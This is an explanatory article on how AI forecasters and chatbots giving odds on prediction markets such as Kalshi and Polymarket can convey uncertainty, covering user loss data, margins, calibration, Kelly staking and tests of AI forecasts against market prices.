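# How AI commentators should signal uncertainty when users act on their forecasts with money

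## Who gives betting forecasts, and the terms needed to judge them

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract on a football team reaching a final costs 55 cents, and an AI chatbot tells a user that the team has a 60% chance. She can buy the contract within a minute, but whether she should depends on what the 60% figure leaves out: what the chatbot based it on, how often its past forecasts came true, the full cost of the trade, and who is selling at 55 cents.

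An AI commentator is a deployed AI system that gives users probabilities, or prose implying them, about events they can bet on. Its potential audience is large. Monthly trading on the two biggest prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, had reached nearly $24 billion by April 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026). Kalshi told Fortune (2026) that roughly 75% of its visitors do not trade at all, so a commentator often cannot tell whether a user is curious about the news or planning to bet.

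### The kinds of AI commentator

General chatbots reach the most people. In July 2026 OpenAI began showing Kalshi's odds inside ChatGPT for some searches about the football World Cup, its first deal with a regulated betting exchange (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*). The fullest account, DeFi Rate's *OpenAI Begins Showing Kalshi World Cup Odds in ChatGPT Search Results*, includes the site's own tests of the feature. A search for "World Cup Wednesday" produced a match card giving England a 55% chance of advancing and Argentina 45%, labelled "Source: Kalshi". The label was not a link, and users could not bet through ChatGPT. OpenAI described the odds on its help page as for information only. In these tests, the feature covered the World Cup but no baseball or American football games. Neither company disclosed the financial terms. *Kalshi Odds in ChatGPT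 is the Peanut Butter and Chocolate of Things* (Dellinger, 2026) pointed out that the cards named their source but did not disclose whether anyone had paid for the placement.

The 55% on that card was Kalshi's price, not a forecast by ChatGPT. DeFi Rate found that the cards differed from the live price by about one percentage point in both semi-finals, which suggests that they did not update in real time. A user who mistook the card for a second opinion and compared it with the exchange would have seen a disagreement, when the card was probably just showing a slightly older Kalshi price.

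Chatbots also make forecasts of their own, usually without giving a number. An essay in Asterisk (2026), whose author runs a company selling AI forecasts, points out that anyone who asks a chatbot whether new tariffs will survive in court is already getting an implicit forecast. People may be able to bet on the same question on Polymarket.

Other commentators are more directly involved in betting. A betting site can put an AI-written summary of recent news beside a market, one tap away from a purchase. Sportsbooks, the bookmakers that set odds and take the other side of their customers' bets, have built assistants into their apps. FanDuel's chatbot, AceAI, helps users put together bets that need more than one event to happen, according to *Sports Betting Goes Agentic*. The same article describes paid tip services such as MonsterGPT, a chatbot attached to an algorithm that picks winners, which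 costs $77 a month, and Rithmm, which lets customers build their own prediction models and starts at $30. A service called Sire uses AI agents that place the bets and share any profits among customers who have bought in.

Sportsbooks earn money when their customers lose, exchanges when their customers trade, and tip services when their customers renew, and none of these businesses is paid for being candid about doubt.

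The users differ at least as much. For *Two Kinds Of Bettors*, Edelstein (2026) interviewed professionals who use AI to write and test their own models. One of them checked a theory about golf against nearly 120,000 player rounds. Edelstein then asked ordinary ChatGPT three questions about baseball and American football, and got answers that included "Brier score: 0.197, versus 0.230 for simply predicting 36% every time". He admitted he had no idea what this meant. The sentence is fairly informative, and readers can use it to test whether the terms below have been explained properly.

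### How ordinary users fare

*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that Polymarket participants trade with one another, not against the platform. Kalshi works the same way and cites this in its public defence. A spokesperson told Garcia (2026), in *Prediction markets have made betting easier than ever*, that "our model doesn't incentivize people to lose more", whereas a casino or sportsbook wins when its customers lose. The company added that it does not ban winners and that users can exclude themselves or set their own limits. This is a fair point about the exchange's incentives, but it implies very little about how any particular customer will fare. Fees aside, every dollar one trader gains is a dollar another loses, so an exchange can be indifferent to who wins while most of its customers lose to a few.

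That is roughly what the data show, though estimates of how many people lose vary with the method. In April, *You Are Almost Certainly Not Making Money At Polymarket* (Edelstein, 2026) reported that an early version of a large study of Polymarket found that 70.8% of users had lost money. By August, *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), written by three of the study's four authors for Investments & Wealth Review, put the share in profit at about 40%. Pew Research Center followed 11,989 active Polymarket accounts for six weeks in May and June, and its breakdown adds up to 56% losing money. Kalshi does not release such account data, but Futurism reported that a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal there were 2.9 unprofitable users for each profitable one, which works out at about 74% unprofitable. The highest figure, from Scripps News' *Nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users say they lost money*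 (2026), is also the least reliable, because it comes from a survey, and someone can truthfully report having lost money while being ahead overall.

Most of these losses are small. The typical account in the Pew Research Center sample made 46 trades averaging $6.50 and lost less than $2 overall. But 9% of accounts lost more than $1,000 in the six weeks, while 7% gained that much. Among accounts with at least 1,000 trades, a third lost more than $1,000. Frequent traders are probably over-represented, because the researchers found accounts through recent trades on ten busy markets. The imbalance between large losses and large gains is greater over a longer period. PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big* reports that Bloomberg examined wallets active since the start of 2025 and found that almost twice as many had lost at least $1,000 as had gained that much. One of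 the young men who showed Garcia their Kalshi records had lost about $10,000 of his roughly $20,000 in savings in five months.

The gains go to very few accounts. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, analysed 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* reported that the top 1% of accounts took 91%, about $23 million, on the US midterm elections of November 2026. Akey and colleagues also found that successful traders post offers at a price they choose and wait, while unsuccessful ones accept existing offers. Economists call traders who post offers makers and those who accept them takers. The American Prospect cites a study of Kalshi in which takers lost an average of 1.12% per trade and makers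 gained the same amount. The Roosevelt Institute, a think tank that wants tighter rules, bases the total in *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) on takers' losses. Posting offers does not guarantee a profit, since the biggest losers also act as makers, according to the Investments & Wealth Review summary.

If the user with the 60% forecast acts on it within minutes, she will almost certainly be a taker, accepting a 55-cent offer that somebody else chose to post.

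Sources disagree on whether prediction markets treat casual users worse than sportsbooks do. Jordan Bender, an analyst at the bank Citizens, used data from a startup called Juice Reel and found that the bottom quarter of prediction-market users lost about 28 cents of every dollar wagered in their first three months, against 11 cents on traditional gambling sites. Landymore, in *An Analysis Just Found Something Extremely Unflattering About What Happens to Users*, reports that Kalshi called the data "flat-out wrong" and accused Juice Reel of extortion, then withdrew the extortion charge while still disputing the numbers. Juice Reel's founder stood by the data and said Kalshi was the one that had applied pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi Claims ‘Extortion,’ Then Recants in Feud Over User Losses* (2026). Chepkova (2026), in *Only $500K+ Traders Make Money on Prediction Markets, Report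 Finds*, reports that a second Citizens note, covering July 2025 to mid-March 2026, also found retail users losing at a higher rate than on sportsbooks, but the note used Juice Reel's data too, so it is not independent confirmation. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money, While Top 1% Claim 76.5% of Gains* (2026), compared Polymarket with the British gambling regulator's figures for 2024 and found users losing at about the same rate as online gamblers. The safest reading is that ordinary users lose on average in both places, but nobody has yet measured the two sets of losses in the same way.

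None of these datasets records who consulted an AI before trading, so they cannot show whether AI commentators reduce or increase losses, but they do indicate the sums involved. The average trader in the Pew Research Center sample spent a little over $600 in six weeks. Six weeks of a $77-a-month tip service cost about $106, so someone betting that much would need the tips to add nearly 18 cents of profit per dollar staked to cover the subscription.

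### Price and margin

Traders read a contract's price as a probability. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) uses the standard convention that a contract bought at price *p* has a market-implied probability *p* of winning. A price of 55 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it wins therefore implies a probability of about 55%.

A price gives only an approximate probability, for two reasons. An exchange has two prices at any moment, one for buyers and one for sellers, and analysts usually take the midpoint, as Asterisk does. If the user can buy at 55 cents and sell at 53, the midpoint gives 54%, though she still pays 55 cents. Prices also differ systematically from how often events happen. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examines more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and finds that prices were informative and became more accurate as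 closing time approached, but that cheap contracts won far less often than their buyers needed to break even after fees. A plain-language account of the same work, also titled *Makers and Takers* (Whelan, Bürgi and Deng), reports very large average losses on contracts priced below 10 cents.

Margin is the charge a bettor pays through odds, fees or the gap between buying and selling prices. In the example above, a contract on the team winning costs 55 cents and a contract on it losing costs 47 (a dollar less the 53-cent selling price). Buying both costs $1.02 for a certain return of $1, so the margin is 2 cents. A 2-cent fee on the purchase would raise the user's full cost to 57 cents. Sportsbooks build the margin into the odds. If a bookmaker returns $1.91 per dollar bet on either side of an even contest, the odds imply a probability of 1/1.91, or 52.4%, for each side, and the two add up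 to 104.7%. The bettor can expect to get back 0.5 × $1.91, or about 95.5 cents, per dollar bet. Margins compound in the combined bets that an assistant like AceAI helps to build. A bet on two such contests returns $3.65 per dollar (1.91 × 1.91) if both bets win, when a fair return would be $4, so the expected loss roughly doubles to about 9 cents per dollar.

The percentages on ChatGPT's World Cup cards added up to exactly 100, as probabilities should, but they left out the bookmaker's margin, which readers couldn't calculate from the card.

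### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a commentator gives each of a hundred teams a 60% chance of winning and 60 win, it is well calibrated at that level; if 52 win, it is overconfident by eight points. Calibration is judged over many forecasts, so one result can hardly refute it. Asterisk describes a Kalshi contract on German COVID cases that traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant arrived, and then paid out. Three in every hundred contracts at that price should pay out, so this result is only weak evidence that the price was wrong, however bad it looks.

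A well-calibrated forecaster can also be useless. If home teams in a league win half their matches, a commentator that says 50% before every match is perfectly calibrated but gives users no idea which home teams are more likely to win. It lacks discrimination, the degree to which a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A second commentator might give half the home teams an 80% chance and the rest a 20% chance. If those two groups win 80% and 20% of their matches, this commentator is as well calibrated as the first and also distinguishes strong teams from weak ones.

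The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the team wins and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it loses. In the league above, the commentator that always says 50% scores 0.25, and the one that says 80% and 20% scores 0.16. A third that ranks the teams equally well but exaggerates, saying 95% and 5%, scores about 0.18. Its discrimination gives it a better score than the first commentator, but its poor calibration makes its score worse than the second's.

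We can now interpret ChatGPT's message to Edelstein. If an event happens about 36% of the time, always forecasting 36% scores 0.230. The model scored 0.197, which is about 14% better, so its forecasts contained some information. But this only shows that the model beat a constant guess, and a bettor needs to know how it compares with the price.

That comparison is much harder to win, or even to judge. Suppose the user's team really has a 60% chance. A forecaster who says 60% will score 0.2400 on average, and a market at 55% will score 0.2425. That gap of 0.0025 is tiny compared with the variation from luck in individual matches, so it would take about 1,500 independent bets of this kind for the difference to reach two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for telling skill from chance.

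### Two kinds of uncertainty, and what a commentator can signal

A forecast that a team has a 60% chance of winning already expresses one kind of uncertainty, the chance in the event, because the team may lose. It does not express uncertainty about the probability, which is doubt over whether 60% is the right number. Nobody seriously doubts that a coin from the bank has a 50% chance of heads. Someone who knows nothing about tennis and has to rate two unknown players will also say 50%, but might move to 80% after a minute's reading. Similarly, one chatbot may base its 60% on thousands of comparable matches, and another may base it on three news articles. If a user rewords her question and gets 52% one time and 68% the next, the difference does not come from the match. A commentator that adds "but anything can happen on the night" only repeats the chance in the event, which doesn't help the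 user judge how far to trust the number.

A commentator can therefore signal how probable the event is, what the number is based on, and what it cannot be used for. The basis includes whether the number is a market price or the system's own estimate, how old it is, and how accurate earlier numbers of the same kind were. As for the limits, a 60% probability does not by itself make a 55-cent contract worth buying or determine how much to stake. ChatGPT's World Cup cards gave the probability and part of its basis, by naming Kalshi, but the limits were on a help page.

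The available research covers these signals unevenly. Betting theory gives the conditions a number must meet to justify a bet, assuming the number is right. Tests of AI forecasts against market prices provide evidence on whether it is right, and therefore on what a commentator may honestly claim about its basis. Experiments on probability words and confidence displays examine how readers interpret "likely" or "60%, low confidence", and studies of reliance and of warnings measure whether people then act differently. Audits of betting products can establish what commentators tell users now, including their errors, but not what users do next. The longest record of people handing money decisions to software comes from robo-advisers, automated services that mostly manage diversified funds. A bad recommendation from one of these seldom loses the whole stake, whereas a 55-cent contract on a losing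 team pays nothing.

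## When a stated probability is worth acting on

A user needs an edge, which is the amount by which the true probability exceeds the full cost of the bet. Suppose the forecast gives a team a 60% chance and a contract is priced at 55 cents. The 2-cent fee from the earlier example raises her full cost to 57 cents, so if the forecast is right, her edge is three points, not five. She would gain an average of 3 cents per contract, or 5.3% of what she spent. If the true chance is 55%, as the price implies, she would lose an average of 2 cents per contract, or 3.5%. Nobody can observe the true chance, even after the match, so she is always acting on an estimate of her edge.

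### How much to stake

Betting everything on each favourable contract maximises average profit, but Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, point out that over many such bets the probability of bankruptcy approaches 1. The standard alternative is the Kelly stake, which John Kelly published in 1956. It is the share of a bankroll that maximises its long-run growth if the bettor's probability is right. For a contract that costs *q* and a believed probability *p*, it is

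(*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

Staking a share *f* of the bankroll leaves 1 − *f* of it after a loss and 1 − *f* + *f*/*q* after a win. Because gains and losses multiply from one bet to the next, Kelly's rule is to choose the *f* that maximizes the average logarithm of these two amounts, which gives the formula. At that stake, a win multiplies the bankroll by *p*/*q*, and a loss multiplies it by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*).

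The same 60% forecast can justify very different stakes. At a price of 55 cents, a user who believes it should stake 0.05/0.45, or 11.1% of her bankroll, which is $111 out of $1,000. Counting the fee lowers the stake to 0.03/0.43, or 7.0%. If she also moves her belief halfway to the price, to 57.5%, the stake falls to 0.005/0.43, or 1.2%, which is $12.

The fee reduces growth proportionally more than it reduces the stake. If the 60% probability is right, the fee cuts the growth of a Kelly bettor's money from about 0.5% per bet to less than 0.2%, and raises the number of bets needed to double the bankroll from roughly 136 to 375.

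### Why calibration is not enough

A commentator's assurance that its forecasts are well calibrated is not enough reason to bet on them. The commentator in the earlier league example is well calibrated, but it says 50% before every match, although half the home teams have an 80% chance of winning and the rest have a 20% chance. Suppose the market prices those teams correctly, at 80 and 20 cents. A user who trusts the commentator would value every 20-cent contract at 50 cents and, using the Kelly formula, stake 37.5% of her bankroll on each one. When the price is 80 cents, she would make the same mistake in reverse and bet against the home team for 20 cents.

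These contracts are fairly priced, so before fees she neither gains nor loses on average. But she stakes so much that her bankroll shrinks anyway. Each win multiplies it by 2.5 and each loss by 0.625. Two wins in ten bets, the most likely result, leave her with about 15% of what she started with.

*Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (Pitcan, 2026) tests a standard football model on Italy's Serie A. The model rates each club's attack and defence from past goals. For home wins, it had a calibration slope of 0.995, where 1 is ideal, against 1.103 for bookmakers' closing prices. Yet the prices gave better forecasts in all seven test seasons because their discrimination was better. When Pitcan blended the two forecasts, the best results came from giving the model zero weight. A second model, built from shots on target, earned a weight of 0.35 when blended with the first,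 so each model contained information the other lacked. The second model's weight fell to zero when it was blended with the price, which already reflected the information in both models.

Pitcan also corrects an earlier study by the same author, which fed bookmakers' odds into its models and then compared the models' accuracy with the bookmakers'. A model that is given the odds and only comes close to matching their accuracy has probably lost some of the information in them. The same caution applies to a chatbot that looks up Kalshi's price before giving its own estimate.

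Calibration still matters. *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Sports Betting* (2024) reports that Walsh and Joshi earned much higher returns when they chose models for calibration rather than accuracy. But that result compares two ways of choosing a model, and a bettor also has to know how the chosen model's probabilities compare with the price.

### Growth depends on beating the price

A formula in Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, a test in which every AI model lost money on average over a simulated Premier League season, makes that comparison exact. For someone who stakes by the Kelly rule and pays no fees,

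growth per bet = (distance of the price from the truth) − (distance of the forecast from the truth).

The distance between a true probability *t* and a stated probability *x* is *t* ln(*t*/*x*) + (1 − *t*) ln((1 − *t*)/(1 − *x*)). It is zero when the two are equal and grows roughly with the square of the gap. The bankroll grows only if the forecast is closer to the truth, by this measure, than the price is. The forecaster who always said 50% fails because the market's distance from the truth was zero and the forecaster's was large.

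For the 55-cent contract, growth is about +0.5% per bet if the true chance is 60%, and about −0.5% if it is 55%. If the true chance is 57.5%, growth is almost exactly zero, even though each contract earns 2.5 cents on average before fees. This happens because the user's stake is twice what the true probability would justify.

*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2023) gives a simpler version for bets at roughly even odds, where growth is 2 × (edge² − error²) whenever the bettor still sees an edge. With a true edge of 5 points, an overestimate of 5 points removes all the growth, and an overestimate of 10 points makes the bankroll shrink three times as fast as a correct estimate would make it grow. Underestimates do less harm, since at worst they stop the bettor from betting. Even allowing for that, the formula implies that full Kelly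 staking loses money over time once the typical error is more than about 1.2 times the true edge. A bettor with a real 3-point edge would therefore lose money over time by staking full Kelly on the forecasts of a commentator that is typically wrong by 4 points.

### Turning accuracy into profit

These results concern one staking rule. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, ask whether someone whose forecasts score better than the market's can always find a profitable way to bet. Their theorem covers any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters get their best average score only by stating what they really believe. The Brier score qualifies. Each such rule has a matching betting strategy, which the authors call proper betting. For the Brier score, the strategy is to buy contracts in proportion to the gap between forecast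 and price. Its expected profit is

score gap + divergence − liquidity loss.

The score gap is how much better the forecast scores than the price, on average. The divergence is how far the forecast is from the price. The liquidity loss is the extra cost of an order large enough to use up the cheapest offers. Proper betting makes an expected profit whenever the score gap is positive and the divergence is at least as large as the liquidity loss.

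With only two outcomes and the Brier score, the theorem is a line of algebra. If the true chance is *t* and the user buys 2(*p* − *q*) contracts, her expected profit before costs is

2(*p* − *q*)(*t* − *q*) = [(*t* − *q*)² − (*t* − *p*)²] + (*p* − *q*)².

The expression in square brackets is the score gap, and the last term is the divergence. For 100 contracts bought at 55 cents each on a 60% forecast, the terms are as follows.

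| True chance | Score gap | Divergence | Profit before fees | Profit after a 2-cent fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +$2.50 | +$2.50 | +$5.00 | +$3.00 |
| 57% | −$0.50 | +$2.50 | +$2.00 | $0.00 |
| 55% | −$2.50 | +$2.50 | $0.00 | −$2.00 |

In the middle row, the price is closer to the truth than the forecast is, and the user still profits before fees. Gu and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a forecaster says 90%, the price is 50 cents and the truth is 60%. The forecast is off by 30 points and the price by only 10, but each contract gains an average of 10 cents because the forecaster was right that the price was too low. However, a bettor who applied the Kelly formula to the 90% forecast would stake 80% of her bankroll, and if she kept doing so, she would typically lose about a quarter of her money per bet.

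Forecasters who are more accurate than the market can also lose money. In another of the paper's examples, an event has three possible outcomes, which the market prices at 10, 89 and 1 cents. The forecaster gives them probabilities of 61%, 39% and 0%, and the true chances are 5%, 10% and 85%. The market and the forecaster are both badly wrong, but the forecaster has the better Brier score. Someone who bets only on the biggest disagreement buys the first outcome at 10 cents when it is worth 5. The forecaster was right that the second outcome was far too expensive, but this bettor doesn't use that information. A user who asks a chatbot for its single best bet follows much the same strategy.

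The third example has prices of 80, 10 and 10 cents, forecasts of 64%, 32% and 4%, and true chances of 10%, 10% and 80%. The forecaster again has the better Brier score, but a Kelly bettor who follows the forecasts expects to lose 28% of her bankroll. The paper attributes the loss to the Kelly rule treating the forecast as the truth. More specifically, the growth formula suggests that the bettor loses because the price was closer to the truth on a logarithmic measure, which heavily penalises giving 4% to something that has an 80% chance. So a commentator that claims to be "more accurate than the market" on one score may be less accurate on the score that matters for a particular way of staking.

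A second theorem in the paper shows that proper betting is essentially the only strategy with this guarantee. For a single yes-or-no contract, this means little more than buying if the forecast is above the price, but it matters more across many events. Suppose contracts on eleven events are each priced at 50 cents. A forecaster correctly gives one event an 80% chance, and gives each of the other ten 55% when the true chance is 45%. Overall, the forecaster has a better Brier score than the market. On average, buying one contract on each event still loses 20 cents in total, while buying six on the first event, where the disagreement with the market is six times as large, and one on each of the others gains $1.30.

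Gu and colleagues extend the strategy to markets with separate buying and selling prices, where it sometimes results in no trade. In the running example, betting on the team costs 57 cents with the fee, and betting against it costs 49 cents (47 plus the same fee), so a forecast between 51% and 57% justifies neither bet. If a chatbot's forecast shifts by several points when a user rewords her question, it can easily move out of that range.

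*Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (Hubáček and Šír, 2020) proves that a market taker can profit from a model that is worse than the market, provided that the model's errors are sufficiently unrelated to the market's. This is possible because a taker can choose which quotes to accept, while a market maker has to quote a price on everything. A mediocre forecast can therefore be worth acting on, but only if the mispricing is large enough to cover the costs, and takers on Kalshi have lost money on average.

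### How doubt about the number counts

Suppose the chatbot adds that it isn't sure about the 60%, and that the true chance is equally likely to be 50% or 70%. At a full cost of 57 cents, the user loses an average of 7 cents per contract in the first case and gains 13 in the second, so the average gain is still 3 cents. In Hubáček and Šír's return equations, only the mean of the bettor's belief affects the expected return on a single bet. The Kelly stake doesn't change either, because the average logarithm of the bankroll is also linear in the probability. For a user with no other information, "60%, low confidence" therefore justifies the same single bet as "60%, high confidence".

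But the user can also learn from the price. The less evidence there is behind the 60%, the further she should move towards 55%. Beygelzimer and colleagues give the forecast a weight of *t*/(*t* + *t′*) if it rests on the equivalent of *t* observations and the price on *t′*. With evidence worth 20 observations against the market's 80, her belief should be 56%, which is below her full cost, so she shouldn't bet. With evidence worth 100 against 80, it should be about 57.8%, and the Kelly stake is 1.8%. In this example, a bet makes sense only if she gives the commentator a weight of more than 40%.

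Betting on a chatbot's probability against the market price takes a lot of trust in the chatbot. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that, in theory, a rational trader facing other rational traders should give her own opinion no weight, because the price already reflects what everyone knows. People still trade, and some of them are right to, but the paper also cites an online forecasting contest in which the simple average of all entries beat 99.7% of the participants.

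Professional bettors usually allow for error by staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. The trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) stakes a quarter, because its probability "is itself an estimate". *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (2017) explains that treating estimates as true probabilities leads to overbetting, which raises risk and lowers returns. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, when there are no fees, staking half the Kelly amount is the same as moving one's belief halfway to the price and then staking the full Kelly amount.

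With fees, halving the stake is no longer the same as moving the belief halfway to the market price. Half of the 7.0% stake is 3.5%, well above the 1.2% that the user gets by moving her belief halfway to 55%. Halving the stake is equivalent to moving her belief halfway to 57 cents, the price including the fee, as if the fee were part of the market's opinion about the match. Moving towards the price can also cancel a bet, which staking a fraction never does. Data Golf, a golf forecasting site, says on its betting blog that it first assumed including market odds in a model could never turn a good bet into a bad one. For a simple average of forecast and price, that is true only when trading is free.

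Grady and colleagues were responding to Benter's *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (2008). Benter, one of the best-known professional users of betting models, did not act on his model's probabilities alone. His system for betting on horses combined them with the probabilities implied by the public's bets, and according to Grady and colleagues, he also staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount.

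### Which forecasts users act on

Users bet on the forecasts that differ most from the market price, and these are disproportionately the ones the commentator got wrong. This can happen even when the commentator is well calibrated. Suppose it says 60% for a large number of teams, half of them priced at 65 cents and half at 55, and the prices are right. Sixty per cent of the teams win, so the commentator is well calibrated. But the user buys only the 55-cent contracts, which win 55% of the time.

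The more markets a user looks at, the more the model's highest forecast tends to overstate her edge. If ten contracts are all correctly priced at 55 cents, and a model is right on average but typically off by 5 points in either direction, its highest forecast will average nearly 63%. With a hundred contracts, it will average between 67% and 68%. The apparent edge rises from nearly 8 points to more than 12, but the true edge before fees is zero in both cases.

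In experiments, the treatment with the highest estimated effect tends to have an estimate that is too high, according to *Valuing Winners* (2026). Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review in which the average winning bid for a jar worth $8.00 was $10.01. In one of Aldous and Bruss's auction models, bidders offer what they think the item is worth and the winner pays that bid, so the winner loses exactly the amount of the overestimate.

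Some AI forecasters seem especially prone to losing bets when they disagree strongly with the market price. Gu and colleagues label a group of models, including versions of GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1, "brittle" because they usually stay close to the price, but the share of their bets that win falls steeply as the disagreement grows. The advice to bet more when the disagreement is larger is sound only for a forecaster who already outscores the price. In the paper's simulations of forecasters who did worse than the market, a strategy that held back on large disagreements lost less.

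How far the model should move its estimate towards the market price depends on how far prices and the model's estimates typically are from the truth. Suppose prices are typically off by 2 points and the model by 5, and that the errors are independent. A 5-point disagreement then implies a true edge of about 0.7 points before fees, so a 2-cent fee on a $1 contract would turn the trade into a loss.

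### When many users get the same tip

A popular chatbot may give the same 60% forecast to thousands of people at once. The first to act buy the contracts on offer at 55 cents, and later buyers pay 56, 57 and so on. At 58 cents, the 2-cent fee brings the full cost to 60, so buyers can expect no profit even if the forecast is exactly right, and at higher prices they can expect a loss.

In the idealised market of Beygelzimer and colleagues, where everyone bets by the Kelly rule, the price settles at the average of all traders' beliefs, weighted by their money. If people following the tip believe 60% and hold a tenth of the money, and everyone else believes 55%, the price rises only to 55.5 cents. They would need 60% of the money to push it to 58 cents. But many Kalshi and Polymarket contracts are thinly traded, so a tip could have a much larger effect on an obscure market than on a World Cup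 semi-final.

A rising price can also look like independent confirmation of a chatbot's forecast. A user who sees the price move from 55 to 58 cents may conclude that better-informed traders agree with the chatbot, when the buyers were other people using the same chatbot. Asking a second AI may not help much. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.70 between the errors of copies of one language model. By the paper's formula, ten such copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more copies barely changes that. For models from different developers, the correlation was 0.40, so ten of them are equivalent to about 2.2. These were small models answering trivia questions chosen to expose common misconceptions, so the figures may not carry over to forecasts by current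 systems. It is still plausible that current chatbots make many of the same errors, since they draw on much of the same news.

### What a bettor would need to be told

The break-even price is the easiest thing to tell users. "If our 60% is right, this contract is worth buying below 58 cents before the fee" takes one subtraction to work out and remains useful when the price moves. Users also need to know whether the commentator looked at the market price before making its estimate. If it didn't, they need to move the estimate towards the price themselves, but if it did, doing so would count the price twice. The commentator should also tell users if the tip is the most promising of several hundred that the system scanned, because its apparent edge is then probably inflated.

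The most valuable figure for the user is how often events happened when the commentator said 60% and the price was about 55 cents. This is harder to supply than a general calibration record, which covers every occasion when the commentator said 60%. Her break-even rate is 57%, so buying at that price would have made money if 60% of those events happened and lost money if 56% did. Telling a true rate of 60% from one of 57% with reasonable confidence would take about 1,100 independent cases. A commentator without that record can still give its estimate, but it has no good grounds for presenting the five-point gap between its estimate and the price as an opportunity.

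## Tests of AI forecasts against market prices

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. This helps a bettor less than it seems to, because she has to beat the market price. A few recent models have scored slightly better than market prices, but most have scored worse, and very few tests have used real money.

### Forecasting skill

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The top system came from Cassi AI, and the group also included entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system searches for news, collects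 forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. It scored better than the superforecasters, but if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a lead at least that large about 41% of the time.

The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so comparing them with AI depends on a statistical adjustment for the difference in questions. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and says the results are more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters than with AI outperforming them.

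Metaculus, a forecasting website, has people and bots answer the same questions in the same months, and hides the professional forecasters' answers so that bots can't copy them. In spring 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions. On a yes-or-no question, one point means giving about 1% more probability to what happened (50.5% instead of 50%, for example). The margin of error was about 3.6 points, so the result was a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the summer 2026 round, they led by only 0.26 points (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

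Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July that Metaculus forecasters gave bots a 15% chance of winning that summer's Metaculus Cup. AI systems then took the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

These results come from specialised systems, which differ from the general chatbots a user might ask for a probability. In the spring round, Metaculus also entered 65 bots of its own, each made from a standard model, a fixed prompt and, in the best cases, a news search. None reached the top ten, and only one reached the top twenty. Small teams of bots trailed the professional team by about 2 points, compared with 4.5 for the best single bot.

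Chatbots are even less accurate when they answer without searching. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the wording of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, while always stating the average frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1. These scores may overstate the models' forecasting ability, because some of their training data ran past June 2025. Li and colleagues did not compare the models with market prices, but the modest gain over a constant guess suggests that an AI commentator should tell users whether it looked anything up.

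### The ForecastBench reanalysis

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from four sites: Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The instructions forecasters receive for each of these questions include the site's own probability, recorded ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used these probabilities to test whether forecasters add anything to the price.

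Each forecast's score is its squared error minus the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due, so a forecast that matches the price scores zero and a more accurate one scores below zero. To measure the effect of luck, Dominus drew 2,000 random resamples of the questions for each of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, and recorded how much the average score varied. Because some of the 527 entries will look good by chance, Dominus then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the reported findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were worse than the market and none was better. For the other 85, the results were too uncertain to show whether they were better or worse.

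Dominus describes these 442 as scoring worse than the price they had been shown, but the price in step one is ten days newer than the one in the instructions and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843). The newer price is the right comparison for a bettor because it is closer to what she would pay, but the older price is fairer for judging whether a system improved on what it received. Measured against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard (75%) did no better than if they had submitted that price unchanged.

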